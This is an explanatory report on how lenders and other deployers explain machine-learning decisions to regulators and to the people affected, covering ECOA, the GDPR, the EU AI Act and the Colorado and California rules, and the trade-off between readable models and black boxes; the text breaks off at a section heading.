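# Explaining Machine-Learning Decisions to Regulators, and What Understanding a Model Does for Its Security

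## Why regulators ask for explanations

A machine-learning model is a computer program that makes predictions using numbers that a training procedure has worked out from past examples, rather than rules that a person wrote. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay, insurers to set premiums, employers to sort job applications and public bodies to choose which cases to examine. Explainability is the extent to which people can find out why a model produced a particular result. It became a regulatory matter because decision-makers are often legally expected to give reasons, while many of the most accurate models don't provide reasons that a person can easily follow. In November 2024 about 54% of European banks were using AI to score credit, according to Schwartz, Wang and Fang's *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), but older, simpler statistical methods still dominated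 the modelling of default, mainly because people can understand them.

When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant may ask why, because she suspects a mistake or wants to know what would change the answer next time. The bank's supervisor, the public authority that checks whether banks are safe and obey the law, may ask too, usually about thousands of refusals at once. The bank also has reason to ask, because it risks money on these predictions. For corporate lending, Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) adds to this list the other lenders who share a loan and whoever reads the file after a default.

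### Written rules and trained models

A bank could write a rule to refuse anyone who missed two payments last year, and a refused applicant's lawyer could ask the rule's author why two payments and not three. Nobody writes a trained model this way. Engineers choose a type of model and its features, which are inputs such as the share of a credit limit in use, and supply past loans with known outcomes. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until the predictions fit those outcomes closely. The model scores each new applicant, and the bank refuses those whose score passes a cutoff.

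The simplest trained model in common use is the scorecard, which gives each feature a number of points and adds them up. In credit, the points usually come from logistic regression, which adds up effects in log-odds. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives a conversion. If information raises an applicant's probability of default from 10% to 20%, the odds rise from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25, and the log-odds rise by 0.81, the natural logarithm of 2.25. The scale is convenient because effects that multiply the odds add in log-odds.

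Here is an invented scorecard for the refused applicant, in which higher means riskier (many published credit scores run the other way):

| Feature | Log-odds of default |
|---|---|
| Starting value for everyone | −3.0 |
| 85% of credit limit in use | +0.8 |
| A late payment in the past year | +0.9 |
| Credit history of only two years | +0.4 |
| Total | −0.9 |

A total of −0.9 corresponds to a 29% chance of default. If the bank's cutoff is 20%, or −1.39 in log-odds, the bank rejects the application, and anyone can check that decision by hand. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, attribute the scorecard's standing in regulated lending to the fact that each coefficient corresponds to a risk factor that an auditor can inspect. A readable model is one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation.

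The readability of a conventional scorecard limits what it can express. As Sudjianto and Burakov point out, it gives 85% utilisation the same value in a spotless fifteen-year file as in a two-year file with recent arrears. Boosted decision trees remove that restriction. A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the features (is more than 80% of the limit in use, and if so, is the file under three years old?), and each path ends in a number. Boosting builds small trees one after another, often hundreds of them, each reducing the error left by the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers to get the score. High utilisation can then affect one applicant's score more than another's. But because each tree combines several features, it is hard to say how much any one of them contributed, and the lender has no table of points to give a regulator.

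A neural network sends the features through layers of small calculations, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. The values in the middle layers have no names, so someone who has every weight still does not know what any of those values measures. Such networks can have more parameters than there are data points to fit, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, which supports financial supervisors worldwide. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of parameters and produce text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from likely continuations, so the same question can get different answers.

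Large boosted models and neural networks are called black-box models because people can see the output but cannot readily follow how the model produced it from the input. A model can be a black box even to a bank that has all of its parameters.

### What the explanations are for

*Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) lists soundness, accountability, transparency and fairness as recurring themes in official guidance on AI in finance. These correspond closely to four uses of an explanation: keeping firms sound, holding somebody to account, contesting errors and exposing discrimination.

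An applicant can contest a decision only if she can find out what went wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving a person enough information to demand that a past decision be revoked. The paper distinguishes this from recourse, which helps her get a better decision in future, and from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all.

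If the late payment in the invented scorecard belongs to a stranger with a similar name, removing it lowers the applicant's total to −1.8, a 14% chance of default, and she gets the loan. She would also get it with the late payment still counted if she paid down her balances enough to remove the 0.8 they add, which would bring the total to −1.7. If the bank tells her only to use less credit, its explanation is true and its advice is sound, but the error remains. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the input would have changed the outcome, are an inefficient way to find faults in the data or the computation. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) raises similar doubts about other common explanation methods. The problem is worst for people with sparse credit records, which International Banker's *To Improve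 Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) calls "thin files", because models that fill the gaps with other kinds of data may misjudge them.

Discrimination is harder to see from a single refusal because it often shows only as a difference between groups. Kanziga and colleagues studied a hybrid model, a scorecard with a boosted-tree correction on top, and measured how much of each person's prediction came from the scorecard, which is the readable part. On survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, the share of people in the mostly opaque category was 18 percentage points higher for rural people than for urban people. It was 32 points higher for people with primary schooling or less than for those with more, and men and women hardly differed. People in that category would get weaker explanations, whatever the decision.

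The result has two limitations. The data recorded whether people had a bank account, not whether they defaulted. The measure also depends on the size of the scorecard's prediction, so a low predicted probability alone can push a person towards the opaque category, which may explain some of the gap.

A model can also discriminate through what it predicts. One of Huang and Grote's examples is a model that predicts health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Such a model would be unfair even if its explanation for every patient were accurate.

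Supervisors also worry about the firm's survival. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a warning from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that a complex model can underprice risks without anyone noticing until the losses reach the insurer's balance sheet. Catching this takes someone who can challenge the model's results. The Swiss regulator FINMA has observed that people cannot critically assess results that nobody can understand, explain or reproduce. As early as 2001 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules on bank capital, held that a black box that a bank's own staff do not understand well "does not provide confidence over the rating process". Supervisors distrust such models mainly because they cannot tell from outside whether a good result was luck.

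Engineers can estimate a model's reliability without understanding how it works, by testing it on cases kept out of its training. If those cases are numerous and future applicants resemble them, the test score is a good estimate of real performance. Huang and Grote set out this argument and add that some researchers regard explanations as a sanity check at most, and better data preparation as a more efficient remedy. The argument is weakest where it assumes that future applicants will resemble the test cases. Huang and Grote write that machine learning is rife with models that do very well in training and then fail in use, because circumstances changed or because the model exploited a misleading cue. Loans can take years to go bad, so a lender may discover the change late.

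Finally, someone has to be accountable for the decision. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, released a guide for its examiners. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), a bank remains responsible when its AI breaks the law, and a person who merely clicks "approve" does not count as oversight. Reviewers need the skills, the facts and the power to stop the system, and they don't have the facts without some explanation of why the model scored an applicant as it did.

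Some philosophers object that asking for explanations holds machines to a standard that nobody applies to human institutions. The objection is reasonable for a single decision, since a loan officer's reasons can be inadequate too, but it is less convincing for a model that scores every applicant, because one flaw repeats in every file.

### Competing definitions

Regulators have no agreed definition of explainability, and the differences matter. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect several definitions. US agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", which a bank could arguably satisfy with an account that only engineers can follow. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles many governments have adopted, says the people affected should get easily understood information about how the outcome came about. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority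 asks how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The international insurance supervisors look for understandable, transparent and relevant insight into how a system decides.

Newer wordings have a different focus. In 2021 the OCC defined explainability by how well bank staff understood a model's processes and outcomes. Its 2026 guide applies mainly to generative systems and agents, and uses the US government's new term "super intelligence" for AI. It includes explainability among the factors for rating a system's risk. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the question is whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for its legal duties, such as the notice it must give a refused borrower.

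In Britain, the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that a working group of the AI Consortium, a forum of regulators and industry, chose an outcomes-based definition of explainability as understanding how decisions come about and whether systems behave as intended. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, accepts that firms may be unable to explain complex systems in technical detail. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA still expects consumers to know when a firm uses AI, what part the AI plays, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. A bank could meet that expectation without telling a rejected applicant which feature led to the refusal.

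The terms "explainability" and "interpretability" are not used consistently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model gave an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings led to that output, while the US standards agency NIST uses the two terms in nearly the opposite way. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also treat explainability as a matter of degree, so a supervisor may judge a model explainable only "to a certain extent". Anyone answering a regulator's request should first look up that regulator's definition.

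### Documenting a model and understanding it

Local and global explanations are easy to confuse. A local explanation gives the reasons for a single output, such as the late payment and heavy use of credit that carried one applicant past the cutoff. A global explanation describes the whole system, including its purpose, its data, the features that matter across all applicants and how often it errs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that customers mostly want local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators are more concerned with global ones. Yet *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on AI in the public sector, finds that policy texts don't specify which kind they require, or whether it should come before or after the decision.

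Understanding why the system behaves as it does is harder than either. It means knowing enough about the regularities the model relies on to predict what it will do in a case nobody has tried. With a scorecard, this takes almost no extra work, because its table applies to all applicants. A late payment, for example, adds 0.9 to anyone's score. Engineers can also compute a neural network's score for any applicant exactly, but each result applies only to that applicant.

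For a typical black-box model, a competent team can hand over exact records of:

- the data, down to the source and date of each past loan
- the code that trained the model
- the settings, such as the number of trees or layers
- the test scores, for all applicants and for particular groups

The same team may be unable to say what the model will do with an unfamiliar input, such as an applicant whose kind of income hardly existed when the past loans were made. Publishing the model's parameters does not solve this problem. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that a language model's future behaviour and limits remain hard to assess even when anyone can download its parameters.

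Many firms understand their models less well than that, because they buy them. A Bank of England and FCA survey, summarised in the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), found that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves, against 24% for systems from outside suppliers. Most firms relied on vendors' assurances and contracts for bought-in systems, which made up 53% of the highest-stakes systems. The survey's detailed figures generally rest on 105 full responses and, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) stresses, describe only the participating firms. The figures are also self-reported, and a team with complete records could easily mistake those records for understanding.

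Tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try, so a model with flawless documentation and excellent test scores can still contain a fault that appears only on other inputs. An attacker needs only to find one such input or plant the fault beforehand, and the defender cannot rule out such a fault by reading the documentation.

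## Finding out what the person affected must be told

A lender that refuses the same application from people in Ohio, Vienna and Denver has to explain the refusal in three different ways. The law that applies depends on where the person is, what the lender decided and how large a part the model played, and it sets what the person must be told and by when. Two laws can cover one refusal, and a notice that satisfies one may fall short under the other.

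### Which law applies

The most settled of these duties applies only to credit in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1970s federal statute against discrimination in lending, requires creditors to give their reasons when they refuse credit or worsen its terms. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, sets out the requirements for this notice. No equivalent federal rule requires private employers to tell job applicants why they were rejected, so outside lending much depends on state law.

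The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), known as the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, covers a much wider range of decisions, including those in education, employment, housing, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing insurance law on algorithms count as compliant, and organisations under the federal health-privacy law are largely exempt. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the state's Department of Law also considers that the Act does not bind state and local governments, although it encourages them to comply.

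The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies across sectors. Its Article 22 concerns any decision that has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU and to those outside it that offer goods or services to people there.

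ECOA requires a lender to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a loan officer decided on instinct or the bank used a neural network. Under the GDPR, the model's role matters a great deal, because Article 22 applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". For some years this seemed to leave a loophole. A credit agency could argue that it only calculated a score and the bank made the decision, while the bank could argue that it did not know how the agency calculated the score.

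In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The agency therefore has to answer the applicant's questions, even though it was the lender who turned her down.

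Colorado sets a lower threshold. The Act covers a system that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a manager who asks an AI tool to rank several hundred applications and mostly interviews the people at the top. The manager chooses whom to hire, but the law firm thinks the ranking may well have materially influenced the result.

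The same manager could fall outside California's rules, which also start on 1 January 2027. They apply only where a system substantially replaces human decision-making, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026). They don't apply if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. In the EU, SCHUFA's reasoning would arguably bring the manager under the GDPR if she followed the ranking almost mechanically. An employer who wants to rely on human involvement therefore needs evidence of what the human did.

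### What an American lender must state

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for most of Regulation B, publishes official comments on the rule, and ECOA protects creditors who follow them in good faith. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* covers the adverse action notice, which a refused applicant receives.

A creditor has 30 days to notify an applicant after the application is complete, meaning that the creditor has all the information it normally considers. The notice can either give the creditor's reasons or, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains, tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for them. If she asks within 60 days, the creditor has 30 days to reply. A creditor need only notify larger businesses within a reasonable time.

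The notice must give the principal reasons, and they must be specific. The rule sets no number, though according to the comments, more than four are unlikely to help. A reason can be as short as "length of residence", and the creditor need not add that the period was too short. For the refused applicant in the invented scorecard, a sufficient notice could list a late payment, the share of her credit limit in use and the length of her credit history. She would learn nothing about points, cutoffs or what would have changed the result, but she would probably notice if the late payment was not hers.

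Two further requirements are hard to meet with a black-box model. The reasons must relate only to factors that the system actually scored, and the creditor must not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily against her, the notice has to mention the car, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. A creditor whose model has several hundred features must therefore know which of them drove the refusal, and can't give a reason that sounds sensible but played no part. Ticking a reason on the regulation's sample form is not enough if the creditor actually used a different factor, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal rules. The comments accept several methods of selecting the reasons, including comparing the applicant's points on each factor with other applicants' averages.

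Many lenders combine a score with a person's judgement, and the comments require reasons from whichever stage the applicant failed:

- If the score alone leads to the refusal, the reasons must come from the scored factors.
- If she passes the scoring stage and an officer then turns her down, they must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model scored some of the same things.
- If her score falls in a grey band and an officer refuses her after a further look, they must come from both stages.
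- If one fact triggers automatic refusal, such as a bankruptcy, the notice must name that fact.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a second federal law, often applies to the same refusal. It requires a creditor to disclose that it relied on information from outside sources, such as a credit report. If the creditor used a credit score, it must give the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent enquiries was one of them. These factors can differ from the reasons ECOA requires, because they explain the credit agency's score and not the lender's decision to refuse the loan. The CFPB's comments state that listing them does not replace giving the ECOA reasons.

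### What the CFPB withdrew, and what it changed in 2026

Between 2022 and 2025, lenders also had two CFPB circulars on algorithms to consider. Circular 2022-03 took the position that a creditor could not excuse a vague notice by claiming that its model was too complex to understand. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) discussed the sample forms and gave examples. If a model marked an applicant down for her profession, a notice citing "insufficient projected income" would probably be inaccurate. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" would probably be too general.

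On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This did not change the law lenders must obey, though some may have taken it as permission to be vaguer. The CFPB had said its circulars imposed no legal requirements on outside parties, so withdrawing them removed none. Circular 2023-03 took its central sentence, that reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", from the official comments, which still contain it.

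Lenders and applicants no longer have the agency's reading of the borderline cases. The comments allow a creditor to name a factor without explaining how it affected the decision, so a lender can now argue more easily that "purchasing history" is specific enough. The counter-argument is that a category covering thousands of possible purchases doesn't identify the factor that the model scored, and no circular now settles the point. Applicants can still sue under the statute, and state authorities can still act, as Massachusetts did in its 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest.

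The CFPB has since changed Regulation B through a final rule, which it issued on 22 April 2026 and which took effect on 21 July. According to KPMG (2026), the CFPB now reads ECOA as not covering unintentional disparate impact, which occurs when a practice treats everyone alike on its face but disadvantages a protected group. The rule does not change other federal statutes, such as the Fair Housing Act, or state laws on the subject. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule in court.

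In late August 2026, a month after the change, the comments on section 1002.9 still contained every notice requirement described above. A lender may now face less federal risk under ECOA for a model whose results differ between groups, but it must still give each refused applicant accurate reasons.

### The European right to an explanation

For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision", but it is part of the preamble, which courts use to interpret a law and which creates no duties by itself. Article 22(3), which is binding, gives people subject to automated decisions the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision, but does not mention explanation. Article 15(1)(h) gives them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the disagreement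 was about what those words meant.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions. They read Article 15(1)(h) as requiring only a general account of how a system works, which an organisation could write before deciding anyone's case. Selbst and Powles replied the same year that information is "meaningful", as the article requires, only if the person can do something with it, such as contest the decision. Their reading calls for something close to an explanation, even if the article does not use that word.

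The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in 2019 because it had told her little more than that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting".

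CK still got no explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already said enough, and CK went back to court. The judges there noticed that the information the agency had given her, including a score, showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had evidently found the opposite. They suspected that the agency's explanation was false.

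In its ruling of 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The right covers how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced for the person concerned. The Court relied partly on recital 71, but mainly on the practical argument that people cannot effectively contest a decision before they understand the reasons for it, so the rights in Article 22(3) would lose much of their value without an explanation. The Court therefore agreed with those who had argued that a right to explanation exists, though it was more cautious about how much detail the right includes.

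The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and show which of their personal data the system used. The organisation must provide it even if the system is complex. The word "actually" matters most for CK, because the agency must account for the assessment that led to her being refused, including why it differed from the favourable one it had shown her.

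A technical expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving CK the mathematical formula, her value on each factor and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the law, because neither is concise and intelligible. Even though the invented scorecard is a readable model, sending it to the refused applicant as a bare table of log-odds would probably fail, but a few sentences based on the table could succeed.

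The Court suggested that the Austrian judges could accept a counterfactual explanation, which CK could follow without mathematics. Huang and Grote's doubts about using such explanations to find errors apply here too, because the Court had just said that the right to an explanation exists mainly to let people contest decisions. The safest practice is to give both a counterfactual and a list of the personal data the model used, with their values. CK can ask for the data anyway, since the Court pointed out that the opening words of Article 15(1) entitle her to check that they are correct.

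Checking whether the explanation is true is harder. The expert had proposed giving CK a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could test the agency's account against them. But the list would contain other people's personal data, and the agency also claimed trade secrecy. The Court ruled that an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal other people's protected data or trade secrets must hand that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A country cannot make that decision in advance, so the Court rejected an Austrian provision that as a rule denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

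Unlike the American notice, the detailed explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR comes only if the person asks for it. The organisation then has one month to answer, and can extend this by two months for complex cases.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right the Court recognised concerns automated decisions, so an applicant is probably outside Article 22 if a bank employee seriously weighs a model's score against other evidence before refusing the loan. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers many such cases. It entitles the person to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, when the deployer based its decision on a high-risk AI system's output. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it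 harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

High-risk uses include scoring creditworthiness, recruiting, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding on public benefits. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so a request about a fully automated refusal should normally be based on the GDPR. Article 86 sets no deadline for an answer.

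It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It is in Chapter IX of the Act, which on the original timetable applied from 2 August 2026. In 2026 an amending law, the digital omnibus, moved the starting dates for the main duties on high-risk systems, which are in Chapter III and include the technical file. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws regulate.

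Read literally, a postponement limited to Chapter III leaves Article 86 already in force. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III, so a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. Anyone who intends to refuse a request on this ground should first check the amended Article 113 for the dates. A lender building a process now should have it ready by December 2027, and many applicants can use the GDPR in the meantime.

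### Colorado's notice, and California's

The Colorado Act requires a deployer to give notice before it uses a covered system, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the outcome is bad for the person, the deployer must also give her a second notice, which must reach her within 30 days of the decision. This notice must describe the decision and the system's part in it in plain language, and explain her rights. The deployer must also tell her how to find out more, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data that the system used.

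The statute does not explicitly require the deployer to give its reasons. The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have added that requirement. Under the draft, citing "internal standards or policies" was too vague, but citing the applicant's credit score and length of employment was specific enough. If a reason rested on a score about the person, such as a risk score of 82 out of 100 for property damage, the notice had to disclose the score and the data behind it. If a reason rested on an inference, such as a guess at a job applicant's social and economic status from her work history and location, the notice had to identify the inference. ECOA does not require this much detail in its notice.

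That draft is no longer current. *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a revision of 6 October changed the contents of the adverse-outcome notice. *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Department adopted rules on 19 November and that they become final 20 days after publication. Anyone drafting a notice should take its contents from the adopted text and treat the August examples only as a sign of what the Department had in mind.

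A lender can send one notice instead of two if it satisfies ECOA, the Fair Credit Reporting Act where that applies, and Colorado's requirements. An ordinary ECOA notice usually doesn't meet Colorado's requirements because it need not disclose the use of a model, but Colorado's Act allows the lender to add a short statement disclosing it, with instructions for finding out more.

The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. She can have someone else's late payment removed from her record, but she cannot demand a correction of the score itself. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and enough information to understand the principal factors behind the model's output, so the deployer needs to give its staff the reasons even where the notice omits them. The deployer may decline a review that is not commercially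 reasonable, but under the adopted rules it must support that refusal with specific evidence.

Deployers that buy their models depend on the developer for much of this information. The Act requires developers to supply what deployers reasonably need for their notices, but lets them withhold trade secrets if they say they are doing so. Deployers must pass on details about the system and its data only to the extent that the developer has supplied them, so applicants learn less when a developer withholds information.

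Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation. The law takes effect in January, but enforcement may start later. The AI company xAI has sued to block the Act, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask the court for an injunction. The attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

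California requires a fuller notice before use than Colorado does. The notice must describe, among other things, the kinds of personal information that affect the output, how the business uses the output and what happens to people who opt out. Zweifel-Keegan reports that a person can also ask for the system's purpose, how it processed her information, what it produced and how the business used the result. The business must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools. The rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households.

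| Law | Decisions | Model's part | What the person learns | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B (US) | Refusing or worsening credit | Irrelevant | Specific principal reasons, or the right to request them | Normally 30 days from a complete application |
| GDPR Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 (EU) | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | Solely automated, including a score on which the decision-maker draws strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied, and which personal data the system used | On request, normally within one month |
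| AI Act Article 86 (EU) | Listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | The deployer relied on the system's output | The system's part and the main elements of the decision | On request, with no fixed deadline; start date open to argument, December 2027 at the latest for these uses |
| Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (Colorado) | Seven areas, including lending, jobs and housing | More than a trivial factor, and affects the outcome | The decision, the system's part, how to find out more, and the person's rights; further contents in the adopted rules | Before use, then within 30 days of an adverse decision, from 1 January 2027 |
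| Privacy regulations on automated decisions (California) | Lending, housing, education, jobs and health care | Substantially replaces human decision-making | The system's purpose, how it processed the person's data, its output and how the business used it | Before use, then on request, from 1 January 2027 |

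## Choosing between a readable model and a black box

The choice of model is the first technical decision because it affects how hard the duties in the last section are to meet. A lender with a scorecard can read the reasons for a refusal from the table of points. A lender with a black-box model needs a separate method to calculate the reasons, must check that the results are true, and must defend both the model and the method to a supervisor.

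### Three kinds of readable model

The invented scorecard gave 0.8 to an applicant using 85% of her credit limit. To calculate such a number for a conventional scorecard, the lender divides each feature into bands and compares how common each band was among past defaulters and among people who repaid. If 20% of defaulters and 9% of repayers used more than 80% of their limit, the ratio is 2.2. Its natural logarithm, 0.8, is the band's weight of evidence. Logistic regression then multiplies this by a coefficient. A coefficient of 1 leaves it at 0.8, and a smaller one reduces it, typically because late payments or another feature already account for part of the same risk.

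A single decision tree is readable if it is short. For each case, it predicts the most common outcome among past cases that followed the same path. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Readers can see at once that it uses sex, which American law forbids lenders to consider.

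Most software builds decision trees greedily, choosing the best first condition, then the best second one, and never revising earlier choices. According to Rudin, the resulting tree can have 200 conditions when five would be as accurate. Newer algorithms search for the best small tree by adding a penalty for each condition. With a penalty of 0.01, the algorithm adds a condition only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* and found that this search is slow. For yes-or-no outcomes, no readable method was consistently the best, so a lender should try several.

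An additive model adds up contributions as a scorecard does, but uses a curve for each feature instead of bands. To score an applicant with 85% utilisation, a lender reads the height of the utilisation curve at 85%, in log-odds, does the same for every other feature and adds the results to a starting value.

The explainable boosting machine, a widely used additive model, consists of boosted trees that each use only one feature. As Schwartz and colleagues describe, the algorithm fits a small tree using the first feature, fits another to the remaining error using the second, and cycles through all the features up to ten thousand times. The trees for each feature add up to that feature's curve. The software can also include terms for pairs of features, so that high credit utilisation counts for more when the credit file is short.

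### Pneumonia and asthma

In the 1990s, American researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a readable model of if-then rules, trained on the same records, included a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk, and doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

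Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. A hospital that relied on the prediction of low risk to send them home would have taken away the care that lowered their risk. The researchers decided against using the neural network on patients because it might contain the same fault and others that nobody had found.

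Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to these data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using an additive model with some terms for pairs of variables. It was about as accurate as the best black-box models, and it also treated asthma as protective. This time the error was easy to see and correct, because asthma had its own term, which a doctor could delete or redraw. Lenders can make the same mistake. If a bank phones certain borrowers at the first sign of trouble, its records may show them as safe when in fact the calls kept them out of default.

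### Boosted trees with monotonic constraints

A lender can also keep boosted trees and restrict their behaviour. The engineer lists the features that should only push the predicted risk in one direction. For example, more late payments should never lower it. During training, the algorithm rejects any split that breaks this rule and limits the values further down the branch so that later splits cannot reverse it. The rule then holds for every tree and for their sum.

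The lender can now guarantee that another late payment will never improve anyone's score. But the size of the effect depends on the rest of the applicant's file, so the lender still needs a separate method to work out the reasons for her score.

The guarantee also assumes that nothing else changes, which is sometimes impossible. Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so it can't change while both of those stay fixed. Sudjianto and Burakov treat all three as a single block for this reason. The engineer also has to think of the constraint. Requiring that asthma never lower the predicted risk would have prevented the pneumonia fault, but only if somebody had suspected the fault.

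### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2019) argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models rather than black boxes with explanations. She describes such an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, the lender could use it and discard the original, so it must be wrong in some cases. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes one decision in ten, and the person affected cannot tell whether hers is one of them. This argument applies less directly to Shapley values, which divide up the model's actual score, though they have problems of their own.

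She also points out that complicated models need more data, which creates more chances for error. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

Cynthia Rudin's most disputed claim is that readable models are often as accurate as black boxes when the data are tables of meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the data and correcting them.

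She also reports that the three-rule list above was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. This shows that a secret model is not always more accurate than a simple one. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the result is little evidence of how a simple model would compare with modern boosted trees.

Rudin proposes that governments consider banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. Her milder alternative is to require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable methods were.

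### Objections to readable models

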